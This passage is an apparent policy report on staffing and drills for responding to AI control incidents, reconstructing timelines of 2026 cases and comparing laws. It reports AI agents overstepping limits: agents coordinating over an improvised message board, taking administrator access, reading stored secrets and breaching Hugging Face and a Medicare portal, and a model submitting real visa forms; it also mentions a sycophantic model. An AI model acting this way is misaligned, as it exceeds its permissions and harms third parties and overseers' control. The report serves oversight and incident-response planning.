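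According to Curi, the executives worry mainly about the public and political revolt that would follow a disaster. They assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI, and the planning focuses mostly on educating members of Congress beforehand. The executives think new regulation has no chance of passing for now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

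OpenAI told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises, and that it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. This sounds like a tabletop exercise rather than a drill. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company gave the number of participants, the length of the sessions or the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether engineers practised stopping agents. Engineers may well practise this separately, but the Axios story was about politics and would probably not have mentioned it.

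Preparing for the public's reaction is a legitimate part of responding to an incident. RAND's American and European participants also wanted communication plans, but to tell people how to protect themselves or avoid making things worse. A plan to influence Congress mainly protects the company. It could help indirectly if legislators learned enough to avoid a rushed law, but they would be relying on companies with a stake in their decision, the same dependence that worried the European officials.

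Many industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within 6 to 12 months. They may be wrong, and nobody can check their track record because their names are not public. But a laboratory that believed them would have time for 26 to 52 weekly drills before the event, and would not need approval from Congress to run them.

### What the exercises did not measure

No organiser published scores for participants' performance or results from retesting the same people, and none reported using the staff who would be on duty when an incident began. CISA came closest on retesting and staffing. It held a second exercise, and it invited agencies and companies that would take part in a real response. But the second exercise tested a draft playbook, not the people who had attended the first, and CISA did not say whether those who attended either exercise would be on duty at the start of an incident.

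Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* includes an example of a measurable objective from Howard Foard, who runs exercises for the consultancy Booz Allen. A technical team practises its documented procedures while evaluators identify any actions it improvises. RAND's participants could not be assessed this way because they had no procedures and could only improvise. Organisers could still have timed each group's first recommendation, or asked experts to assess every group's final advice without knowing which group had written it.

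Most of the gaps that participants found would remain if the same people simply practised more:

| What participants lacked | What would supply it |
|---|---|
| A way to tell who or what was behind an attack | Technical experts, with access to data from the affected networks |
| An agreed point at which attacks become a national crisis | A written escalation threshold, revised regularly |
| The ability to shut down only the most dangerous machines | A record of the machines, agreements with their owners, and physical switches |
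| An independent judgement of a model's dangers | Government evaluators, and the right to obtain information from developers |
| A way to communicate if the telephone network fails | A separate system, and drills in using it |
| A message for the public | A decision on what to ask people to do, and text written beforehand |

Two of the rows call for skilled staff, who would need practice in working quickly. The others mostly call for equipment, legal powers or decisions. This supports the view that a response body should begin by filling such gaps, but less strongly than it first appears, because organisers only gathered people for a couple of hours to discuss what was missing. A group can easily notice in a discussion that it has no plan, but it is much less likely to notice that it would carry out a plan badly, since it doesn't have to carry one out.

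These exercises cannot show that training would have helped, because nobody gave the same crisis to a trained group for comparison. Participants struggled to respond to a crisis for which they had never seen a plan. RAND chose a format that needed no preparation so that it could include a wide variety of people. The agreement between exercises is also weaker evidence than it looks, since RAND and RAND Europe ran seven of these sessions in almost the same way.

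Smith and colleagues at RAND may answer part of the question by repeating the scenario with new conditions, as they plan to do. For instance, they might let participants identify the attacker quickly or give them a finished playbook to criticise. If a group that knows the attacker still cannot choose a response, investing in attribution would achieve less than the first four groups hoped.

The same format could test whether an escalation threshold saves time. Researchers would give a one-page threshold to half the teams, chosen at random, and record how long every team took to recommend its first action. Suppose teams take 40 minutes on average without the page and 25 with it, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. The researchers would need about 34 teams for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so RAND's four runs would have been far too few. With four people in each team, that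 is 136 participants, slightly fewer than attended CISA's two exercises.

A response body could fill some of those teams with its own duty staff and test them again six months later with a different scenario. This would show whether they still used the threshold or had gone back to debating whether the attacks amounted to a crisis.

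## How AI laboratories and governments responded to real incidents

Laboratories and governments dealt with real control incidents in the summer of 2026, and two have timelines detailed enough to show where responders lost time. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

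The delay in each case has up to four parts. Detection ends when staff notice that something is wrong, and attribution ends when they know whose agents did it. Internal escalation ends when someone with the authority to act does so. Outside notice ends when the affected organisation or its government hears about the incident.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November.

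| Part of the delay | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 days (July 11 to 19) | 55 days (June 18 to August 12) |
| Attribution | About a day (July 19 to 20) | No extra time, because OpenAI found the breach in its own records |
| Internal escalation | 5½ hours from the alert until staff began stopping the agents | Unknown |
| Outside notice | The same day as attribution | 29 days (August 12 to September 10) |

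OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12 but may have found it earlier. If so, detection took fewer than 55 days and notification took more than 29 days.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the July attack, although the table makes detection look like the company's main problem that month. In late May, a team at the company noticed agents accessing the internet without permission and using a message board that the agents had improvised on an internal server. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

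By late on July 4, the agents' activity had caused the server to stop working. The next day, responders discovered that an unauthorised user had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Agents were on the public internet by the early hours of July 8.

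The response on July 5 was good by the standards of ordinary security work. The team kept the evidence, which the last line of the duty officer's checklist is meant to ensure. But they repaired a faulty server when the bigger problem was a group of agents looking for faults. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of detection and response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or understand what the agents' messages meant. On-call staff had found the board eight days earlier, but the information had not reached those leaders.

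An escalation threshold might have changed the decision on June 27, but better monitoring would not have, because the monitoring had worked. Agents in a hacking test can be expected to set off security alarms, so on-call staff had some reason to treat this alarm as normal. A rule that a senior manager must review any contact between agents in separate tests would have spared them that judgement. An earlier drill could also have helped if it had included an alarm that looked like part of the test but was not.

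The on-call staff may also have let the test run because engineers usually have to explain themselves only if they stop an expensive test unnecessarily. Drills would not remove that incentive. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which of these remedies would have worked.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. The criticism seems fair, but hindsight makes the June alert look clearer than it was. To judge the on-call staff, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Stopping that test also might not have prevented the attack, because the agents broke into Hugging Face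 during later tests, after responders had rebuilt the server.

### The alert on July 19

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its network. It was just after 5 a.m. at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Responders began stopping the agents at 17:37 UTC. By then, the agents had read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and taken control of one of the company's machines. The first of these happened 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a team that stopped the agents within two hours would probably have prevented both.

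Of the delays in the two cases, this one most resembles the duty officer's night, and practice had the best chance of shortening it. But OpenAI does not say when a person first read the alert. If an engineer saw it at once and spent five hours working out what it meant, drills with confusing alerts might have saved time. If nobody looked at it until nine in the morning, a louder pager would have helped more. An alert that automatically paused the agents would have helped either way.

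By this time, the agents' attack on Hugging Face was over. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion early in the week of July 13. Its staff had used AI tools to detect and analyse the attack, and had recognised that an autonomous AI agent system was behind it. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it had finished working out whether the attack had affected partners' or customers' data.

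OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and reported that its investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers. As Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible while trying to warn Hugging Face.

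In RAND's exercises, participants wanted the government to invest in identifying attackers faster. In this incident, OpenAI and Hugging Face mainly needed to share what they knew. OpenAI does not say whether Hugging Face had already found the server's name when they first spoke on July 17. If it had, asking "Could these be our own agents?" in that conversation might have saved three days, and OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they read its passwords. A playbook could include that question. OpenAI had some reason to ask it, since responders had dealt with a compromised server in its test environment only 12 days earlier.

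Once OpenAI knew, it quickly notified Hugging Face, on July 20, and the public, on July 21. Containment took longer. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of models involved, but they later found another version in light use and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert. This supports Saul's case for keeping inventories, because even a faster duty officer cannot shut down a model that is missing from her list.

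### Fifty-five days to notice the Medicare breach

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the breach happened on June 18 and OpenAI gave notice on September 10. Those dates are 84 days apart, or 83 in Australian time, because the breach happened early on June 19 there.

The breach went undetected for most of that time. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident led the company to review its earlier training and evaluation records. Services Australia did not find it independently. At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

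Better monitoring could have shortened these 55 days, but trained responders could not have. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. This monitoring had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

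The drop from 84 days to two is the closest either case comes to a before-and-after comparison, because the company and the country were the same. It does not isolate the effect of the alarm, though, because by then OpenAI had also decided to notify people before it understood everything, and its executives were about to face questions from parliament. The figure also comes from OpenAI itself.

It is expensive to find incidents by searching old records instead of detecting them as they happen. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review around 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using about 7,000 specialised chips. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

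### Twenty-nine days to tell Australia

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the breach to tell Services Australia. Kwon told the hearing this was because staff wanted to understand more of the facts first and thought of the breach as a technical matter to raise with the agency's technical staff. He called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

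It was indeed hard for OpenAI to tell which cases were breaches. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reprints the company's descriptions of what its models did at four Australian bodies. At Services Australia, a model ran commands and retrieved internal files. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. In Victoria, OpenAI could not tell whether the health department had meant the information to be accessible. Sorting through many such cases takes time, but a company can send an email about a possible breach in less than 29 days.

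Despite the extra time, the notice was inaccurate. In its email of September 10, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia confirmed on September 15 that the flaw in the portal was still there, so anyone else who found it could have used it for almost three months.

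Hugging Face had the same choice in July and disclosed the incident within days, before it had finished its assessment. But it was the victim and had less to be embarrassed about.

A legal deadline might have shortened the wait, but most of it would have remained. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. If Australia had had the same limits, counted from August 12, the 15-day limit would have required notice by August 27 and cut the total delay from 84 days to 70. The two-day limit would have cut it to 57.

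A reporting deadline of this kind could not shorten the first 55 days. It could even lengthen them for a company that wanted to avoid reporting, because the deadline starts to run only when somebody looks for a breach and finds one. Regulators would therefore also need to require monitoring.

Only one known incident has tested the European reporting deadline, and the public cannot tell whether OpenAI met it. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the incident, in which agents hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when the report arrived.

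Incentives probably also played a part. *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI disclosed some incidents late because it had discovered them late, and chose not to disclose others at all. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, wrote that the company had refused to answer. A company that delays reporting a breach may avoid bad headlines and possible legal trouble for a while. Kwon did not give this as a reason, and told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations".

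In less than an hour, a tabletop exercise could have raised the question of whom to notify and when. The lawyers, press officers and engineers taking part would soon have found that they disagreed. Someone senior would then have had to decide in writing, including which government offices to call. After that, staff would have needed no special skill to send the notice.

### Nine days inside the Australian government

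OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, in an inbox where the public can report security problems. Services Australia has a cybersecurity centre that operates around the clock, but staff checked this inbox only once a day. They began to assess the email at 2:12 p.m. on September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

After the weekend, on Monday, September 14, the cybersecurity team started checking whether the flaw was real, and the agency's chief information security officer gave other technology executives an early warning. Analysts worked overnight and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday with help from the agency's penetration testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026),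 which cites the Guardian.

The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard the news nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22, 12 days after the company offered a briefing. Like OpenAI, the agency spent time confirming the facts before it told the people above it.

Forwarding the inbox to the round-the-clock centre would have saved most of the first day and a half, and training would have saved little more of it. The delay over the remaining days depended more on people. OpenAI had described a "security vulnerability", which such inboxes exist to receive. The email was unusual because an AI agent had found the vulnerability and used it without anyone telling it to. Someone who had never dealt with a control incident could easily miss why that mattered.

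This makes the Australian side the best case for training in either incident. To test both the inbox and the staff, a drill controller could send a similar email at night, and evaluators could record who read it, whom they told, and when they called the laboratory back. A written threshold could partly serve the same purpose, for instance by requiring staff to tell the AI Safety Institute the same day whenever a company reports that its agent acted without instructions.

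The slow reaction mattered less because the agent had finished using the portal in June. If OpenAI had used the same inbox to warn of agents still active, the first 36 hours could have been the most damaging.

Once ministers knew, the government moved faster. Albanese spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced the breach on September 23, four days after the news reached his office. The government then set up a taskforce, began a rapid review and started to consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. It also ordered departments to urgently check the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The released messages show that officials had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Agreeing on a public message with the company beforehand would have reduced that worry.

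### Plans, drills and missing evidence

OpenAI had on-call staff in June. In August it said it was adding escalation triggers and clearer decision rights to its "existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan", which had apparently left unclear who could decide to stop a test of misbehaving agents. OpenAI's description of its response does not say whether anyone consulted the plan in June or July, or whether the on-call staff had ever practised stopping a test. Information Age's account of the first five days at Services Australia mentions no playbook or earlier exercise.

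Independent investigators had little chance to examine how OpenAI responded. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but they studied only how the agents behaved. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which excludes both the June 27 decision and the July 19 alert. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's key findings, but as an adviser retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

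Reuters also mentions the incidents that Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed, but doesn't give the dates needed for a similar breakdown. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. That is somewhat reassuring, but it also relies on a company's search of its own records.

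OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, so the two cases with good timelines are a small part of even one company's record. They are also unlikely to be typical. Outsiders would not hear about agents that a well-drilled engineer stopped within five minutes, or about a breach that nobody noticed. Public cases therefore tend to be those that staff caught late, which could make responders look worse than they are and hide the successes of any training they had.

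The two cases cannot show what rehearsal would have changed, because both concern the same laboratory and no similar organisation that had rehearsed faced the same agents. The estimates of time saved assume that one step changed and everything else stayed the same. If staff had stopped the agents sooner on July 19, for example, they might have missed the stored files that led them to Hugging Face.

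According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, with investigators having the right to interview staff. They could ask the people on call on June 27 whether they had ever practised stopping a test and whether they thought they were allowed to stop one.

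## Who should keep trained staff, and what is required now

The people on call at OpenAI on June 27 would have had to stop their own company's test. A government officer would have been more independent, but would have known less about the agents and could not have stopped them herself.

A government can set up a dedicated AI unit, add AI specialists to the agencies that already handle cyberattacks and disasters, or leave most of the work to the laboratories. The best choice depends on who has the expertise, who has the authority to act, who can judge a laboratory's conduct independently, and who can find enough extra people when an incident lasts for weeks (surge capacity).

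### The laboratories

A laboratory has the models and the logs and can shut agents down, so it needs its own responders whatever the government does. Sometimes only the laboratory could recognise the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. To an official, these probably looked like they came from careless applicants. Anthropic had the records that explained them, and it reported the episode to the government.

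A laboratory's engineers also have clear authority over its systems, and a large company can move people from other projects when an incident drags on. But the engineers have no authority outside the company's network. Nobody at OpenAI could have ordered Services Australia to take its portal offline, and few AI engineers know how a hospital treats patients without its computers.

The laboratories' main weakness is their lack of independence, as OpenAI's 29-day wait to tell Australia suggests. The companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety have promised some outside scrutiny. They will set up internal teams and hire outside auditors to check their models' safety by the end of December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance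 by the end of January.

An auditor could be very useful if it saw the alerts staff dismissed as well as those they acted on. However, the company hires the auditor, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that AI companies can limit what independent evaluators see, or stop using them. An internal team that monitors models may also be unable to stop them at night.

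### A dedicated government unit

The preparedness office that Wasil and colleagues proposed would be more independent of the companies, but without legal powers it could do little more than advise and coordinate. Ortega (2025) describes possible powers in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a company would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model does not threaten national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument.

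Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help someone without cybersecurity training find and exploit software flaws. If a user without that training does so with the model's help, the company has an incident to report, even if the attack fails. This definition would catch many near-misses, but its usefulness would depend on the claims companies chose to make.

The company would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and get access to the model and its documentation to find the cause. It could then require every relevant company to fix the weakness. A duty officer with these powers would hear about incidents sooner and could require the company to show the evidence. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether "coordinating" containment includes ordering a shutdown that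 the company opposes.

Ortega limits the proposal to publicly released models, so it would probably have missed the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, which OpenAI traced to tests and to its training and evaluation records. He notes that companies could in principle write such cases for models they use internally. After the summer of 2026, lawmakers would have good reason to include those models from the start.

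The proposal borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules, but Ortega would have one agency coordinate containment, investigate the cause and require changes. That agency might have to investigate its own slow response. A separate investigator would cost more but would find it easier to criticise the duty officer or her superiors.

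The United States already has a small specialist body, CAISSI, but it is poorly equipped to take on emergencies. The Associated Press reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute now also serves as its acting director.

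Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others hope that it will bring more prominence and money. Being close to the president would help in an emergency that needs a decision within an hour, but it would be a drawback in judging whether a politically favoured company is telling the truth. This is another reason to keep investigation separate from response.

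### Existing agencies with AI specialists

Federal policy so far mostly favours building on what exists. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Raunak and Cihon quoted in their workshop slides, calls for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine". NIST plans to add AI to its general incident response guide, according to MeriTalk. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

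Agencies that already handle cyberattacks know who runs the power grid and the hospitals. Their staff deal with enough real incidents to keep their skills from fading. They can also draw on other agencies in a large emergency. For example, MeriTalk reports that the council of federal chief information security officers is preparing its second governmentwide tabletop exercise and has set up a working group on AI security governance. But agencies that handle cyberattacks may lack someone who can read an AI agent's logs and judge what it is likely to do next.

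In the United States, CISA would be an obvious place to keep such specialists, because it has held two exercises on AI incidents, published a playbook and helped write the October practices. But no CISA official is among the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that President Trump created in October 2026 to coordinate the government's work on AI. According to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), the four run national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the federal personnel office.

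*As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said that without CISA the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. According to Hoefer, the task force has asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among its leaders, to design how laboratories report incidents. In the duty officer's case, if reports reached the Pentagon first and CISA some hours later, the CISA staff who know whom to call at a water company would start late. CISA could still take part in a response even though it is not among the task force's leaders, and Michael could avoid the delay by having every report go to CISA at the same time.

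It is also unclear what the task force could order anyone to do. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the choice of its head but said, "We still do not know what authority this new role will have", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

CISA's own surge capacity is in doubt. *CISA churn leaves some private sector partners wondering what's next* (Higgins, 2025) reported that the White House's 2026 budget proposed cutting 968 CISA jobs. Chris Gibson, who heads FIRST, an association of incident response teams, told Higgins that he did not see the turnover as "an absolute crisis" and expected private responders to help fill gaps. He also warned that turnover would damage trust in the agency, which takes time to rebuild. Engineers with an embarrassing problem are more likely to call someone they have worked with before.

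An existing cyber agency with a small AI team seems like the best place for the government's duty officer. Such an agency mainly lacks expertise in AI models, and a few good hires can supply much of that. Giving the officer new powers would require legislation whichever agency employed her. The laboratories would keep their own responders to stop AI agents, and a separate body would investigate afterwards.

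### The staffing sum

Keeping one seat filled day and night takes about five people. The seat needs 8,736 hours a year (168 hours a week × 52 weeks). Each person supplies 1,760 hours if they work 40 hours a week for 44 weeks a year, after holidays, illness and courses.

The duty officer might also want an engineer who understands AI agents, and a colleague who reads the playbook aloud and keeps a record. Covering all three roles around the clock takes about 15 people, which is tight. The total rises to about 17, or 5.6 per role, if each of the three daily shifts overlaps the next by half an hour for a handover and everyone spends two hours a week on drills.

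Fifteen people, enough to keep three on duty at any moment, would cost $3 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each, including overheads. That is 30% of CAISSI's budget.

Duty officers would spend most of their time waiting. The TechRadar contributor counted roughly 30 disclosed incidents in four months, a rate of about 90 a year. If each had led to a call that took eight hours to deal with, the officers would have been busy for 720 of the year's 8,736 hours, or about 8%.

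Yet 15 people would be too few for a very large incident. If one required 12 people on duty at all times for two weeks, the work would come to 2,016 hours a week, or about 34 people working 60 hours each. The unit would have to borrow at least 19 people, who would need to have practised with it beforehand.

### Sharing staff with other duties

A body can reduce the time staff spend waiting by keeping only the duty officer awake at all hours. The engineer and the reader could be on call at home, with six people taking turns in each role. Each would be on call one week in six and do an ordinary job the rest of the time. The body would then employ five people full-time for this work and borrow 12 others occasionally, though it would have to pay those 12 for being on call.

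This might add 15 minutes to a response while someone wakes up and finds a laptop. OpenAI would still have had time to act on July 19, because its agents reached the company's stored secrets more than two hours after the alert. If agents spread within minutes, even people already at their desks would probably be too slow, and companies would have to rely mostly on an automatic stop.

The duty officer can also handle ordinary cyber incidents on the same shift, which would give her plenty of practice in classifying events, notifying people and preserving evidence. Short drills could then concentrate on the tasks she rarely does, such as getting a laboratory to stop all its agents at once.

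The drawback is that she may have to do both jobs on the same night. If agents attack a hospital, a bank and a water company, the cyber desk will be busy just when someone has to deal with the laboratory. When the two jobs share staff, a single incident can cause both to fail.

In *How do you prepare leaders for a security crisis?*, Connolly asks who takes over from someone who has worked through the night, and who covers that person's normal job. He runs a security consultancy, but an organization can answer both questions without hiring one. It needs a list of deputies and a written agreement about which of the responder's other tasks will stop. A surprise drill on a busy afternoon would show whether the manager of their normal job actually releases them to respond.

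### What the federal practices ask for

The October practices come closer than most official documents to asking for trained people. Under the heading of organisational and personnel readiness, NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to:

- set indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses;
- run drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting;
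- create channels through which outsiders can report incidents to them;
- work with independent external auditors and evaluators.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the auditors would assess an organisation's protocols for controlling and monitoring agents and for detecting incidents. Organisations should start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The National Law Review adds that organisations should base this decision on a structured assessment, which can cover several runs, and should prepare an after-action report as part of recovering from an incident.

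These are sensible requests, and drills that covered all four stages would test far more than the published AI exercises have. But the practice on drills does not specify how often to hold them, who should take part, or what standard participants should meet. A company could hold one easy simulation and reasonably claim to have followed it. The advice on reporting channels has a similar gap. Services Australia had an inbox for outside reports, but staff read it only once a day.

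The practices are voluntary, but an article in The National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. The new definitions could appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If insurers start asking companies when they last held a drill, companies may take drills more seriously.

The same lawyers advise companies to consider having counsel direct their investigations and after-action reports, so that legal privilege protects both from disclosure. That makes sense for a company that expects a lawsuit, but it could keep other laboratories and the government from learning what went wrong. A company could reduce this problem by writing a separate technical account for them.

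### What companies have promised

In 2023, OpenAI promised safety drills in its first Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, and recommended holding them at least once a year. Anthropic later promised exercises in its similar Responsible Scaling Policy to make sure it was ready for incidents such as an attack on its model weights. Both companies have since rewritten these policies, so the old promises are poor evidence of what their staff must practise today.

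Drills were not a standard part of such policies even before the rewrites. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies and identifies nine components that many of them share. Practising a response is not one of the nine. Eleven of the policies cover the security of model weights, and seven set conditions for halting a model's development, but a company can set such conditions without ever having rehearsed a halt.

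The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, asked companies about incident response for an index of their safety practices. Before the incidents of 2026, OpenAI answered that it had formal response plans, including protocols for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. After the incidents, it said it was adding escalation triggers and clearer decision rights. Its earlier answer may still have been accurate, since a company can have thresholds that do not fit the incidents that occur.

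OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model after finding that the model flattered users too much. That withdrawal is better evidence than a promise. But replacing a public chatbot with an earlier version is easier than finding every agent on a research network, as OpenAI learned in July.

The Chinese developer Z.ai made larger claims. It said it had a written emergency plan, a threshold for using it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. It also reported at least one full live drill or simulation in the previous 12 months, and an arrangement for reaching government agencies within 24 hours. If this is all true, Z.ai has most of what supporters of trained staff want. However, these are the company's own claims, and the index gives no times or scores from the drill. Z.ai also allows up to 12 hours to return a model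 to an earlier version worldwide, which would be far too long if the model's agents were attacking a hospital.

### What laws and guidance demand

Most existing rules require incident reports. The EU's are the most detailed, and are set out in a code of practice that AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code's commitment on serious incidents, signatories must look for incidents, including in media reports and research papers, and give users and others a clear way to report them. After the initial report, due within 2 to 15 days, they must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must include the root cause and corrections, and companies must keep the records for at least five years.

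A company needs competent investigators to do this well, but they could all work office hours. The commitment would help regulators and other companies learn from an incident without ensuring that anyone was ready to stop it.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to remove unlawful content promptly, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated and altered media, also require them to keep records. The Future of Life Institute notes that the reporting rule is not directly tied to catastrophic events. The rule mainly covers published content, so it does little to prepare for AI agents that break into servers.

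California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they will respond to critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would not have counted on that ground. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report and, like SB 53, does not require drills.

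The Super Intelligence Force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer. But in mid-November the task force was still working on national standards for those reports, as CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* explains. It was also discussing how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that supports sharing information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

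The guidance from Japan's AI Safety Institute binds nobody.

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Report | Plan | Trained people | Tested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal practices, October 2026 | No | Requested | Requested | Through drills | Drills requested, with no standard to meet |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yes, published | No | No |
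| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Yes, published | No | No |
| EU code of practice, commitment on serious incidents | On companies that sign | Within 2 to 15 days | For tracking and reporting | No | No |
| China's 2023 rules | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Japan AISI's guidance | No | No duty | Preparation advised | No duty | No duty |

Lawmakers could require a tested response without prescribing how companies train their staff. Each laboratory would register a telephone number that someone answers at all hours. A few times a year, the regulator would call without warning and ask whoever answered to stop a harmless agent that the laboratory had set up for the test. The regulator would record how long this took and whether the logs survived. The regulator would also need someone on duty to run the test at two in the morning.
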